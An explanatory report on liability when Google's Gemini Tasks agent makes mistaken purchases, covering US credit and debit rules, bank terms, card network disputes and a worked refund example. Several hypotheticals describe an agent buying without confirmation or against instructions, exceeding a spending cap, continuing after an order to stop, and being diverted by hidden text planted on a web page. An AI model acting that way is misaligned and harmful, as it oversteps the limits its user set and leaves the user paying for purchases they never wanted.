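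Each of these measures makes some attacks harder, but Google does not claim they offer complete protection. Woodward wrote of mistakes in Tasks that "we haven't eliminated all of them" and asked users to report problems with a thumbs-down.

### Error rates and early tests

Google does not appear to have published an error rate for purchases in Tasks. Woodward has said that about 1 in 10 Gemini requests can fail because of system errors, according to Android Authority, but he was explaining a change to usage limits, and the figure covers Gemini requests in general. An outright failure is also much less troublesome than a purchase of the wrong item.

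The laboratory studies can't show how often Gemini makes mistakes in real purchases. They use other models, attacks or deliberately difficult tasks, and often have no real user to correct the agent. It would be useful for Google to publish the share of completed purchases that users returned or disputed because Gemini had made a mistake, with duplicates and purchases made without confirmation listed separately. Even a low rate could matter because, according to Rijo, more than 1 billion people use the Gemini app each month, although payments are available to only some of them.

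Independent tests are also scarce. By early December, reporters did not seem to have published a systematic test of card payments in Tasks, and Woodward's purchase of a USB-C charger is the company's own example. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) tried groceries, food orders and rides, and found the experience futuristic but imperfect. That test used screen automation, a separate feature in which Gemini operates apps on an Android phone. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* calls the feature a beta and warns that it may have "unexpected results like purchases".

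## Who pays under US law

If Gemini orders a charger the user didn't want and the shop won't take it back, the user will probably call the bank that issued the card, which must decide whether the user owes the money. Regulation Z governs that decision for credit cards, and Regulation E governs it for debit cards and prepaid accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of both regulations, publishes official comments on how to apply them.

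Both regulations implement laws that Congress passed decades before software could make purchases for people. Congress had in mind a thief with a stolen card, or a relative who borrowed one and spent too much. Much of the uncertainty about Gemini Tasks is over whether an AI agent is more like the thief or the relative.

### Credit cards

Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use, or the amount obtained before the cardholder notified the issuer if that is less. Use is unauthorized when someone other than the cardholder uses the card without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder gets no benefit from it.

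State law determines whether someone had authority. Roughly, actual authority is what the cardholder permitted, and implied authority covers whatever naturally goes with that permission, such as paying the sales tax. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct gives a shop good reason to think that someone may use the card. The purchase can then bind the cardholder even if they had privately forbidden it.

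The $50 limit doesn't reduce what a cardholder could owe for a $37.89 charger. For small online purchases, the identification requirement matters more. An issuer can hold the cardholder liable for unauthorized use only if it has provided a way to identify the person using the card. Under the CFPB's comments, an internet order placed with only the details printed on the card doesn't meet this requirement, so the cardholder owes nothing. It is less clear whether a Google Pay token meets it, because the customer may have unlocked the token with a fingerprint, which the comments accept as identification.

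Before making a cardholder pay for a purchase they call unauthorized, the issuer must investigate. It must also prove that whoever used the card had authority to do so, according to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper by the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks. The CFPB suggests checking whether the purchase fits the cardholder's habits and where the merchant delivered it. These checks work well against thieves but badly with agents, because an unwanted charger bought by an agent would arrive at the customer's own address, possibly from a shop the customer has used before.

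Cardholders can also report a billing error. The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* defines this to include unauthorized charges and charges for goods that the customer did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. Examples in the comments include different goods, the wrong quantity, late delivery and delivery to the wrong place. A complaint about the quality of goods the customer has accepted does not count as a billing error.

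The customer must send a written notice, and the issuer must receive it within 60 days after sending the first statement that shows the charge. The issuer then has 30 days to acknowledge the notice and two full billing cycles, or 90 days at most, to resolve the dispute. In the meantime, the customer may withhold the disputed amount, and the issuer may not report it as overdue. The customer doesn't have to contact the merchant first. A customer who misses the 60-day deadline loses these billing-error rights but keeps the separate $50 limit on liability for unauthorized use.

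The remaining protection applies when a merchant breaks its contract and won't put things right. The cardholder can then refuse to pay the issuer whatever is still outstanding for that purchase, provided they have tried in good faith to settle with the merchant. The purchase must also have cost more than $50 and taken place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of their address. State law decides where an internet purchase takes place, but the charger costs too little to qualify in any case.

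This right only lets customers pass on claims they already have against the merchant. A shop that ships exactly what Gemini ordered has normally fulfilled its contract, so the customer has no claim to pass on.

### Debit cards

The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* treats a debit payment as unauthorized if a person other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit. The test omits apparent authority, which seems to help the consumer, but an exception in the same definition removes much of that protection. A payment is not unauthorized if the consumer gave the "access device" to the person who made it, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer use it.

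An access device can be a card, a code or another way to access the account, so a payment token probably counts. The comments apply the exception to a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed. Someone who lends their brother a debit card to buy $40 of groceries is liable for the full amount if he spends $400. A nearly identical comment in Regulation Z makes credit cardholders liable in the same situation.

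A consumer's liability for unauthorized payments depends on how quickly they report the problem. The table follows *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

| When the consumer tells the bank | The most the consumer can owe |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that the card or other access device is lost or stolen | $50 |
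| After those two business days | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorized payment | No limit on later payments that an earlier report would have prevented, in addition to the amounts above |

The $500 is a maximum, and the amount owed depends on when the thief spent the money. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers* gives the example of a consumer who learns on Monday that a card has been stolen but doesn't report it until Friday. If the thief spends $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, the consumer can owe $500. If the thief spends $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, the consumer owes no more than $150, because liability for losses in the first two business days is capped at $50.

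These deadlines fit agent purchases poorly. Most such purchases involve no lost or stolen card, so the two-day period might never start. A customer who finds an unwanted charge still has good reason to report it immediately, because the bank may disagree about when the period began.

Carelessness doesn't increase what the consumer owes, and a contract can't raise the liability limits. The CFPB also says in its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* that a consumer has not "furnished" an access device if a fraudster tricked them into revealing account details. The CFPB treats a payment as unauthorized when a fraudster hacks into a consumer's phone and pays through the mobile wallet. By the same reasoning, someone who breaks into a customer's Google Account and has Gemini buy a laptop has probably made an unauthorized payment, because the customer never gave that person an access device.

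Debit customers are much worse off when they authorized the payment but there is a problem with the goods. Regulation E's list of errors includes unauthorized payments, payments of the wrong amount and bookkeeping mistakes, but not goods that never arrive. Consumer Compliance Outlook, a Federal Reserve publication, gives the same list. NAFCU's *Disputed Territory* (2020), written for credit unions, points out that only Regulation Z lets customers recover money for undelivered goods.

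### Is Gemini a "person"?

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, and the CFPB uses much the same definition in Regulation Z. Software is neither, so the bank can't easily describe Gemini as a person who received the card. The customer would also struggle to call the purchase unauthorized, because an unauthorized purchase must be made by a person other than the customer.

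A bank could avoid the problem by treating Gemini as the customer's tool. The customer would then have made the purchase, much as someone who sets a maximum bid on an auction site makes the bids the site places automatically. The bank could also argue that the relevant person is Google, the corporation that runs the software. The customer gave Google the use of a card and permission to buy things with it, so Google is in the same position as the brother with the groceries. Under either argument, the customer probably has to pay.

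The wording of the credit card billing-error rule gives the customer a better argument. The rule covers credit extended to anyone other than the consumer or a person with authority. If Gemini is not a person and the customer did not make the purchase, the charge fits that wording. The bank would reply that the credit went to the customer, who was using a tool. A court would probably find the bank's reading more natural, though the customer's argument isn't frivolous.

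Google itself may also have duties under Regulation E. According to the CFPB, a company can count as a "financial institution" without holding the customer's money if it issues an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfers. The CFPB's example is a mobile wallet for sending money from a debit card. If Google Pay met this definition, Google would have to investigate reported errors itself. But Google can reasonably argue that the definition doesn't fit, because the card network creates the token and Google tells customers that it doesn't hold or process their funds.

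### Does the permission end where the instruction ends?

Connecting a card to Gemini gives it a broad ability to pay. An instruction such as "buy a 65-watt charger" is much narrower, and a $40 cap narrows it further. If Gemini buys a 20-watt charger for $43.88, it violates both the instruction and the cap.

The customer can argue that actual authority stopped at $40 for a 65-watt charger, and under ordinary agency law that is probably right. But the comments on relatives and co-workers cover this situation and put the loss on the customer. The customer's liability ends when the bank receives notice that the person no longer has permission. Setting a cap in Google's app or removing the card from Google does not count as notice to the bank. Someone who no longer trusts Gemini with a card should therefore tell the issuer as well as disconnect the card.

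The argument is stronger if the issuer knew about the $40 limit. If the limit reached the issuer with the payment, as Visa's design for agents could allow, and the issuer still approved $43.88, it could hardly claim that the purchase looked properly authorized. Even then, the regulations don't make clear whether the customer would owe $40 or nothing. The comments refer to whole transactions, which suggests that the customer would owe either the full $43.88 or nothing.

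The Consumer Bankers Association reads the debit rule much as this section does. It warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes, though it leaves open whether they have actually handed over an access device. It calls the position for credit cards "at best, unclear". Banks benefit from this reading of the debit rule because they would have to absorb many of these losses if the customer were not liable. But the association presents it as a danger to consumers, and the comments support that reading.

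The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) is more doubtful about applying existing law, and regards the rules on unauthorized payments and canceled contracts as only a partial analogy for software that acts by itself. In its example, a user asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York," and the agent books one far more expensive than the user expected. Because the user never set a limit, it is hard to say whether the agent exceeded its authority.

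At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney took a third position, that AI providers should bear the loss when their software goes beyond its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). This is a view about what the rule should be, and there is a good case for it, because the provider designs the software and is in the best position to prevent the mistake. A cardholder who lends a card to a relative, by contrast, chooses someone they know and can ask for the money back.

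Agency law might already let the customer recover money from Google. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American agency law, defines an agent as someone who agrees to act for another person and under that person's control. Such an agent owes that person duties of care, loyalty and obedience. If Google were the customer's agent, a customer who had to pay the bank for Gemini's mistake could try to get the money back from Google.

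Participants in a 2025 Consumer Bankers Association symposium disagreed about whether these principles apply to software. The definition assumes an agent that can agree to act and understand its duties. A corporation can do this through its staff, but a program can't do it in the same way. Participants also discussed claims for negligence or a defective product, but doubted that many consumers would sue over small amounts. Legal costs would quickly exceed the price of a charger, and many online services use arbitration clauses that prevent customers from suing as a group.

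### Electronic agents and uncorrected errors

Whether the customer has a contract with the shop is separate from what they owe the bank. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. It defines an electronic agent as a program that can act or respond without a person reviewing each step, which describes Gemini well. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. A shop can therefore hold a customer to an order without showing that the customer saw the checkout page.

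The Act's drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool and wrote that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for its results. This supports the bank's argument that the customer made the purchase. But the drafters also foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously, and left courts room to adapt. They did not have to consider a tool that one company runs on its own computers for millions of customers. Arguably, both Google and the customer employ Gemini.

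In New York, the federal E-SIGN Act has a similar effect. It prevents anyone from rejecting a contract only because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The Act does not settle whether the action is attributable to that person, which is the point in dispute.

Section 10 of UETA also covers mistakes. An individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent can avoid the resulting transaction if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the mistake promptly after learning of it, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. A contract can't remove this right. The rule would help a shopper who typed 11 chargers instead of 1 at a shop whose software took the order without a review page.

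The rule helps much less when Gemini makes the mistake. It covers errors by individuals, and the drafters' comments classify an error by the electronic agent as a system error, which the general law of mistake usually governs. Under that law, relief is harder to get for a customer whose own side made the mistake, especially if the shop had no reason to notice it. A customer could argue that they misunderstood Gemini's confirmation screen and that Gemini is Google's electronic agent, but the screen is itself a chance to correct the error, and the customer's contract is with the shop, not Google.

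Section 10 also lets a party avoid the effect of an error if both parties agreed to use a security procedure that would have caught it and only that party used it. This rule may become more important for agent purchases, because a shop that agreed to check the limits in a customer's mandate and then skipped the check could lose the sale. The customer would have to show that such an agreement existed, which is doubtful when Gemini buys through an ordinary web page.

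### Five purchases that go wrong

The table shows the likely results under federal law if the shop refuses a refund. Banks and card networks may offer more protection under their own rules.

| What happened | Credit card | Debit card | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user confirmed the wrong item | User pays | User pays | High for both |
| Gemini bought without confirmation | User probably pays, but has a fair case after forbidding any purchase | User probably pays | Low for credit, moderate for debit |
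| Gemini exceeded the cap | User probably pays | User probably pays | Moderate for both |
| Planted text diverted the purchase | User probably doesn't pay | Could go either way | Moderate for credit, low for debit |
| The merchant never delivered | User doesn't pay | Regulation E gives no right to a refund | High for both |

**The user confirmed the wrong item.** Gemini shows a 20-watt charger on the confirmation screen, and the user approves it without noticing the wattage. The approval gives actual authority for that order, so neither regulation treats the charge as unauthorized. The goods also arrived as agreed, so there is no billing error. The user's best chance of a refund is the shop's return policy.

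The result changes if the shop is at fault. If Gemini ordered a 65-watt charger and the shop sent a 20-watt one, a credit card user can report a billing error, but a debit card user has no equivalent right under Regulation E. If the shop's page falsely described a 20-watt charger as a 65-watt one, the user also has a claim against the shop. For a credit card purchase over $50, the user may be able to raise that claim with the issuer.

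**Gemini bought without confirmation.** The user's position depends partly on what they asked for. A user who told Gemini to buy a charger but expected to approve the purchase first still gave permission to buy, and Gemini carried out the instruction badly. This is similar to the case of the relative who exceeds a limit. The user in Luitel's example has a stronger case because they asked for a shirt but told the agent not to buy it, so they gave no permission for any purchase.

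With a credit card, that user could still be liable if the agent had apparent authority. The shop received a genuine payment from a service the user had connected, and it could not have known about the instruction. A court could decide that the connection made the agent look authorized, or that shops can infer very little about any one errand when a user connects an assistant for many kinds.

With a debit card, apparent authority is irrelevant, but the exception for furnished access devices is a problem for the user. The comment on the exception describes a consumer who hands over the device and grants authority to make payments. A user who had forbidden the purchase could argue that the comment doesn't apply to them. But the exception itself doesn't require a grant of authority, and banks will probably rely on its plainer wording.

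Under both regulations, a charge is unauthorized only if the customer receives no benefit from it, so wearing the shirt could defeat the user's claim. Courts have applied the credit card version of this rule strictly. The Consumer Bankers Association cites *Citibank v. Gifesman*, a 2001 Connecticut case in which a man received $25 a month for letting someone else be a secondary user of his account. He could not claim unauthorized use, even though a different person may have made the charges, because he had benefited from the arrangement.

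**Gemini exceeds the limit.** The shop adds $5.99 for shipping, and Gemini pays $43.88 despite the $40 limit. Under the comments on exceeded authority, the user would probably have to pay with either kind of card. This is only moderately certain because the comments were written with people in mind, and a fixed limit in payment software is more definite than a spoken request to a relative. The user's case would be strongest if the issuer or network had received the limit and failed to apply it.

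If the shop had agreed to a total of $37.89 and then charged $43.88, the user would have a different complaint. With a debit card, this could be a payment of the wrong amount, which Regulation E lists as an error. The cap would then be irrelevant, because the charge exceeded the agreed total.

If hidden text on a web page causes Gemini to pay a different seller from the one the user chose, a credit card user has a good argument that the payment was unauthorized. The person who planted the text had no authority to make the payment. The comments on Regulation Z count a transaction as unauthorized if someone obtained the card by fraud or "otherwise initiated the transaction" by fraud. The attacker never had the card but arguably did initiate the transaction.

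The matching comment in Regulation E is narrower, covering only a person who obtained the access device through fraud or robbery. The user would have to rely on the general definition and on the CFPB's examples of hacked phones and stolen account details. Those comparisons are reasonable, but a hacker controls the wallet directly, whereas planted text misleads software that the user chose to trust. A bank could argue that Gemini made the payment with an access device the user had furnished.

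It could also compare the user to someone who falls for a scam and sends the money themselves. Regulation E generally doesn't treat such a payment as unauthorized, because the consumer made it. The comparison is much stronger if the user approved the diverted purchase on the confirmation screen, and that approval would also weaken a credit card claim.

Not every misleading page amounts to this kind of fraud. If a shop falsely claims that a cheaper charger is out of stock and Gemini buys a more expensive one, the user probably has a complaint about the shop's sales methods rather than a claim for an unauthorized charge.

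**The merchant never delivered.** This is the simplest of the five cases because it doesn't matter that software placed the order. A credit card user can report a billing error and withhold payment while the issuer investigates. The rule refers to delivery to the consumer or the consumer's "designee", so it already allows for someone else's involvement in the purchase.

The credit rule also generally covers purchases through a payment intermediary if the card is charged the full price at the time of purchase. Google Pay should qualify because it passes the card to the merchant. Loading money into a separate wallet and spending it later might not qualify.

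A debit card user has a contract claim against the shop, but it is of little use if the shop has disappeared. Regulation E provides no remedy, so the user depends on the card network's dispute rules. For a purchase from an unfamiliar seller, this difference alone is a good reason to connect a credit card to Gemini instead of a debit card.

### What regulators and courts have decided

The CFPB's published answers on unauthorized payments date from 2021, before consumers had agents like Gemini Tasks. They explain the general principles and can support arguments by analogy, but they don't settle whether connecting an AI agent counts as furnishing it with a card. In January 2026 the Consumer Bankers Association wrote that federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on AI agents in consumer payments and had not indicated that they would soon.

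The anonymous website State of AI made the same point about the furnished-device exception in about May 2026 and added that no court had ruled on it. This is weak evidence, but it fits the bankers' account. *Gifesman* concerned people sharing an account, so it helps clarify what "benefit" means but not how the law treats software.

Regulators could also act against an agent's provider under the general laws on unfair and deceptive practices. In 2023 the CFPB, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and two other federal bodies warned that these laws apply to automated systems. Participants in the bankers' symposium thought a provider might break them, for example, by hiding that its agent favored certain merchants. Such a case could discourage bad behavior, but it would not necessarily determine how a bank must handle one customer's $37.89.

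The bankers' association did not expect the law to change quickly and doubted that it needed to. It noted that the Trump administration wanted AI agents to flourish, and suggested that the industry write private rules covering developers, merchants and banks. Such rules would be faster to adopt than legislation, and would let the companies that might bear the losses decide who is liable.

### The AI AGENT Act

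Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July. Its full name is the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, the bill was pending in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It has no legal force unless enacted.

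The bill would give users the right to appoint a "custodial user agent" to act for them on large online platforms, including in purchases. Platforms would have to give registered agents access on fair terms and could not simply favor their own. This could make it harder for large shopping sites to turn agents away. But the bill is written for agents that use a special connection, and it doesn't address agents that operate the user's browser as if they were the user, as Gemini sometimes does.

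Agents, and in effect their providers, would have duties that users could not sign away. They would have to follow the user's instructions, avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) cites agents' access to credit cards as a reason for these duties. Buying a shirt against the user's instructions would look like a clear breach, while choosing a slightly overpriced charger would be harder to judge.

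Providers would have to register with the FTC, which could remove those that broke the rules and seek civil penalties, in some cases for each affected user. A provider certified by an approved body would be presumed to have complied, though others could challenge that presumption. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would choose or develop standards for proving what a user had permitted and for withdrawing that permission.

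These provisions could produce better evidence about a disputed purchase, but civil penalties normally go to the government, not the customer. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share the loss when an agent acts without authority. Even if the bill became law unchanged, a bank deciding who pays for the wrong charger would still have to apply Regulations Z and E.

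## Contracts, card network rules and disputing a charge

Regulations Z and E limit what a bank can make a customer pay, but most disputes over a purchase such as a charger will be settled without them. Usually the shop takes the item back, or the bank reverses the charge under the card network's rules. The customer has also accepted terms from Google, the bank and the shop, and several banks rewrote theirs this autumn to address AI agents.

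### Google's terms

Under the US Google Pay terms (Google, 2024), an outside shop is the seller and Google is not a party to the sale. Google passes the card details to the shop or its payment processor and then has "no further involvement in the transaction", except that it may display order information the shop sends back. The user should take refund requests and disputes to the shop or the card's issuer.

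These terms took effect in June 2024, almost two years before Google announced Gemini Spark, and Google may have since replaced them or written separate ones for Tasks. But they cover purchases through "some other online interface, such as via the Google Assistant", which Gemini is replacing, so Google could apply them to Tasks as written.

These terms don't describe Tasks well, though. When a person picks a charger and presses the Google Pay button, Google only passes on the card details. In Tasks, Google's software may also have picked the charger. A customer who wanted Google to compensate them for a bad choice would be complaining about how the charger was picked, and a clause about what happens after Google hands over the card details doesn't obviously cover that. Google's other terms may limit such a claim.

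Another clause makes the user responsible for all charges through the Google Account, including "unintended or unauthorized purchases". But under the same document, the issuer's terms remain unchanged and govern what the user owes the issuer. The clause therefore helps Google resist a refund claim but gives the bank no new rights against the user.

Accounts of the November launch mention the customer's card protections but no refund from Google for its agent's mistakes. For agentic checkout, Google told buyers who ended up with the wrong item to contact the merchant. Google has not confirmed that the same applies to Tasks, but it probably does, since the Google Pay terms also direct users to the merchant. That advice suits Tasks less well, because the shop may have sent exactly what Gemini ordered.

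If Google or a seller on one of its own marketplaces sells the item, however, Google processes the payment. If the selected card fails, Google may charge any other valid payment method saved in Google Pay. A customer who chose a virtual card with a $40 limit to block larger charges could therefore have a larger charge go through on another card.

### Wells Fargo's new agreement

On 24 November, a week after Google's launch, Wells Fargo changed the agreement that covers its online and mobile banking. The bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says requests through a third-party AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The bank also reserves the right to block such tools. Anyone who kept using the services after that date accepted the change.

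Under a new Section 15 in Wells Fargo's terms, an agent's instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you" (Faisal, 2026, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*). The bank doesn't review what agents do, even when a prompt injection has manipulated one. Customers are also responsible when an agent goes beyond its instructions, according to *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish comparison of the American banks' terms.

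The part that has drawn the most attention covers switching an agent off. Customers must withdraw the agent's permission in time, keep evidence that they did so, and show it to the bank on request. They stay responsible until they notify the bank. A Wells Fargo spokesperson said that customers can give and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it. That is a fair reason to require notice, but a weaker one for making customers keep the proof. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that the agent received an order to stop but it carries on anyway.

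Wells Fargo already had much the same rule for human helpers. The May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) made customers solely responsible, where the law allowed, for everything an authorized representative did, including transactions "you did not want or intend". The bank now in effect treats Gemini like a bookkeeper or an adult son with access to the account.

These terms probably don't govern a purchase in Tasks. Gemini doesn't need a bank login to pay with a card in Google Pay, and the charge reaches Wells Fargo over the card network, like any other card purchase. In the May version, a customer's credit card agreement also generally took precedence if the two conflicted. But that version did cover credit card accounts, and Faisal describes the new clause as extending to any transaction an agent submits. If an agent buys the wrong thing, Wells Fargo will probably cite Section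 15, and the customer should ask which agreement applies to the card.

### Other large issuers

Two other banks acted before Wells Fargo. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes the restrictions they announced in October, and Colliander follows the changes in their contracts.

| Bank | What it did | When |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Barred third parties from logging in with a customer's details; a customer who lets an outside AI in anyway accepts all losses, including from unintended actions | 27 October |
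| Bank of America | Limited agents' access to deposits until it has settled who is liable; warned customers not to give agents their login details | October |
| Citi | Barred outside agents from logging in or making transactions in its digital banking; later made customers liable even if the AI tool leaks their login details or someone hacks it | October and November |
| PNC | Changed its terms | November |
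| Citizens | Emailed customers a similar message | By late November |
| Wells Fargo | Treated agents' instructions as the customer's own and required proof of withdrawal | 24 November |

Nearly all of these measures are about logins, so they matter much more to someone who lets an agent sign in to a bank's website than to someone who has added a card to Google Pay. JPMorgan's block on agents using card numbers is the main exception.

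The banks also have commercial reasons to keep agents away from deposits. An agent that moves idle money to whichever bank pays the most interest would make those deposits more expensive to keep. The same banks may well be friendlier to agents that shop, because the card issuer earns a fee on each purchase. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and the confirmation in Tasks seems to meet that condition.

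Several of the banks are building their own agents. Citi's new terms don't apply to Citi's agents. By contrast, according to Wells Fargo's summary, a customer who lets other people into an account is responsible for what they do there, even through the bank's own AI tools.

### Protections a contract can't remove

Wells Fargo and JPMorgan both state in their terms that their clauses apply only as far as the law permits. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements, forbids agreements that waive consumers' rights under it. A card agreement also can't make a credit cardholder owe more for unauthorized use than federal law allows. A clause that calls an account thief's purchases authorized therefore shouldn't help the bank. Citi's clause on hacked AI tools looks especially vulnerable, given how the CFPB treats hacked phones.

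The outcome is less certain when a contract defines who has permission. The bank would argue that the customer has waived nothing and has only agreed in advance that the agent acts for them. A court could respond that the bank is using the definition to obtain a waiver the law prohibits. The customer has the stronger argument if they gave no permission for any purchase. If Gemini carried out a permitted task badly, the bank has little need for the clause, because the official comments on relatives and co-workers already support holding the customer liable.

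A contract can still change where the customer brings a claim. Wells Fargo's May agreement sends most disputes to binding arbitration and waives class actions. Bank of America added an arbitration clause to its online banking agreement the same month. NCLC's *Bank of America Adoption of Forced Arbitration Provisions* (2026), a letter from public interest groups, condemned the bank for denying its customers access to the courts. Arbitration doesn't change the customer's rights, but it makes a court ruling on AI agents less likely, and such a ruling would be useful to everyone in this area.

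Faisal points out that Regulation E's liability limits generally cover only personal accounts, so a freelancer should be cautious about connecting a business debit card to Gemini.

California officials are examining whether major banks unfairly shift losses to customers who let AI agents into their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

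### How the networks divide a disputed charge

Visa's and Mastercard's rules bind the banks and, through them, the merchants. The rules give customers no right to sue, and an issuer can decline to pursue a complaint it thinks is weak. But most people who get their money back do so through these rules. They matter most to debit card users, because Regulation E doesn't protect them when goods never arrive.

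An issuer that wants to reverse a charge must pick a dispute category. The merchant's bank normally takes the money back from the merchant, who can accept the loss or send evidence. If the two banks still disagree, they can ask the network to decide. The losing bank then pays fees, often hundreds of dollars, so both banks have good reason to give up a dispute over a $180 order before that point.

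The table lists the dispute categories most relevant to agent purchases, with the numbers banks have used for them in recent years. The card networks occasionally revise these numbers. Customers don't need to know them and only have to describe the problem accurately.

| Complaint | Visa | Mastercard | What commonly defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody else used the card online | 10.4, card-absent fraud | 4837, no cardholder authorization | Evidence that the cardholder took part |
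| The shop sent the wrong or a defective item | 13.3, not as described or defective | 4853, cardholder dispute | An order that matches the item, or no attempt to return it |
| Nothing arrived | 13.1, not received | 4853, cardholder dispute | Proof of delivery |
| The shop charged twice for one order | 12.6, duplicate processing | 4834, point-of-interaction error | Two separate orders |
| A subscription continued after cancellation | 13.2, canceled recurring transaction | 4853, cardholder dispute | No record of the cancellation |

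Agent users can easily misapply the duplicate category, which is meant for a shop that charges twice for one order. If Gemini clicked "Buy" twice, the shop received two orders and sent two chargers, so neither charge is a duplicate under the network's definition. The customer would need to cancel one order or return the extra charger.

Issuers often have 120 days to start a dispute, counted from the charge or, for missing goods, from the expected delivery date. This can be longer than the legal deadline for a billing error, so it can still be worth asking the issuer after that deadline has passed. Under Visa's and Mastercard's zero-liability policies, US cardholders usually owe nothing for unauthorized charges, not even the $50 the law allows. These policies don't cover purchases the cardholder approved.

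Who bears the loss from a fraud claim also depends on how the customer proved their identity. Many online payments use 3-D Secure, the system behind the one-time code or the request to approve a payment in the bank's app. If the issuer has authenticated the cardholder this way, it normally bears the loss and can't pass it to the merchant. According to Adyen's guide for merchants, a Google Pay token from an Android phone can have the same effect. Neither changes who pays when the merchant sends the wrong item or nothing.

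In principle, this division of the loss between bank and shop doesn't affect what the customer owes. But a bank that can pass a $180 loss back to the shop may do so without much thought, while a bank that has to absorb it will probably check more carefully whether the customer is telling the truth.

Since 2023 Visa has also let merchants answer a fraud claim with the customer's purchase history. A merchant can point to two earlier purchases that the customer didn't dispute and show that details such as the internet address, device, account or delivery address match. When Tasks buys through Google's remote browser, the device and internet address won't match those of the customer's own phone, so an honest merchant may lose evidence it would otherwise have. After a few Tasks purchases from the same shop, those purchases may match one another, but that proves little about who gave the instruction.

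PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes Visa and Mastercard as competing to control how software proves that it has permission to pay. Better proof of permission would help in a dispute, but it wouldn't settle who bears the loss when an agent had permission to pay and made the wrong purchase. In TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues*, Mike Lozanoff, JPMorgan's global head of merchant services, said that an agent might hallucinate and buy something nobody asked for, and that it wasn't clear who would have to fix it. For now, a customer should expect the bank to use the ordinary dispute categories, none of which fits a case where the merchant filled the order correctly and the agent made the mistake.

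### What the bank can't see

Banks discussed the same difficulty in November at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. According to PYMNTS, a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. The panel considered how banks could check what a customer had delegated to software. It also raised the concern that an agent could get access to more of a customer's bank account than a purchase requires.

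Unless Google or the network passes on more, the customer's own copies are the only evidence of the instruction the bank will get.

### One $180 order

Suppose a user tells Gemini, "Buy a docking station that runs two monitors, for no more than $200." A docking station connects a laptop to screens and other equipment. Gemini orders one for $180 on 1 December, and three days later the user finds that the one delivered runs only one monitor.

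1. **Find the order.** The Agents page in Google Wallet lists purchases made through Gemini. On an iPhone it is in the Wallet app. Rao and AssembleDebug found in November that Android users had to open wallet.google.com in a browser and tap the menu at the top left, and that the page required a US payment profile. Google has described it as a place for receipts, order confirmations and delivery updates. If the order isn't there, the shop's confirmation email will do.

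2. **Save the record.** The user takes screenshots of the request, any questions Gemini asked, the answers, and the confirmation if it is still visible in the task. The shop's product page is worth saving too, since the shop can edit it at any time. All this should happen before the user deletes the chat or turns off Tasks.

3. **Contact the shop.** If the parcel hadn't left yet, a cancellation would solve everything. Now the user asks for a return, in writing, and keeps the reply. There is no need to explain how AI agents work: "I need the two-monitor model" is enough. Suppose the shop keeps a 10 percent restocking fee and the return postage costs $12. The user gets back $150 and has lost $30, without having to win an argument with anyone.

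4. **Watch the deadline.** If the first statement with the charge goes out on 20 December, a credit card issuer must receive written notice of a billing error by 18 February. Talking to the shop doesn't stop the clock, so a user who has waited three weeks for a reply should write to the bank. A call or a message in the app may start the bank's own process, but a letter to the address for billing errors on the statement is the safest way to keep the legal right.

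A user whose agent is still placing orders should first stop the task, disconnect the card and notify the bank, keeping a dated copy of the message. Wells Fargo may later ask for that copy as evidence.

### Choosing the category

The right complaint depends on what the confirmation screen showed, so the screenshot is very important. In every row of the table, the user asked for a two-monitor dock and received a one-monitor dock.

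| What the user confirmed | Whose mistake | What to do if the shop refuses a refund |
|---|---|---|
| A two-monitor dock | The shop sent the wrong model | Dispute it as the wrong item |
| A dock that the shop's page wrongly described as running two monitors | The shop misdescribed it | Dispute it as not as described |
| A one-monitor dock | Gemini chose badly and the user missed it | Check the card's benefits and ask Google for help |
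| Nothing, because Gemini skipped the confirmation | Gemini | Report it as unauthorized and explain exactly what happened |

The first two are ordinary complaints about a shop, but a debit card user can get the money back through the bank only under the network's rules.

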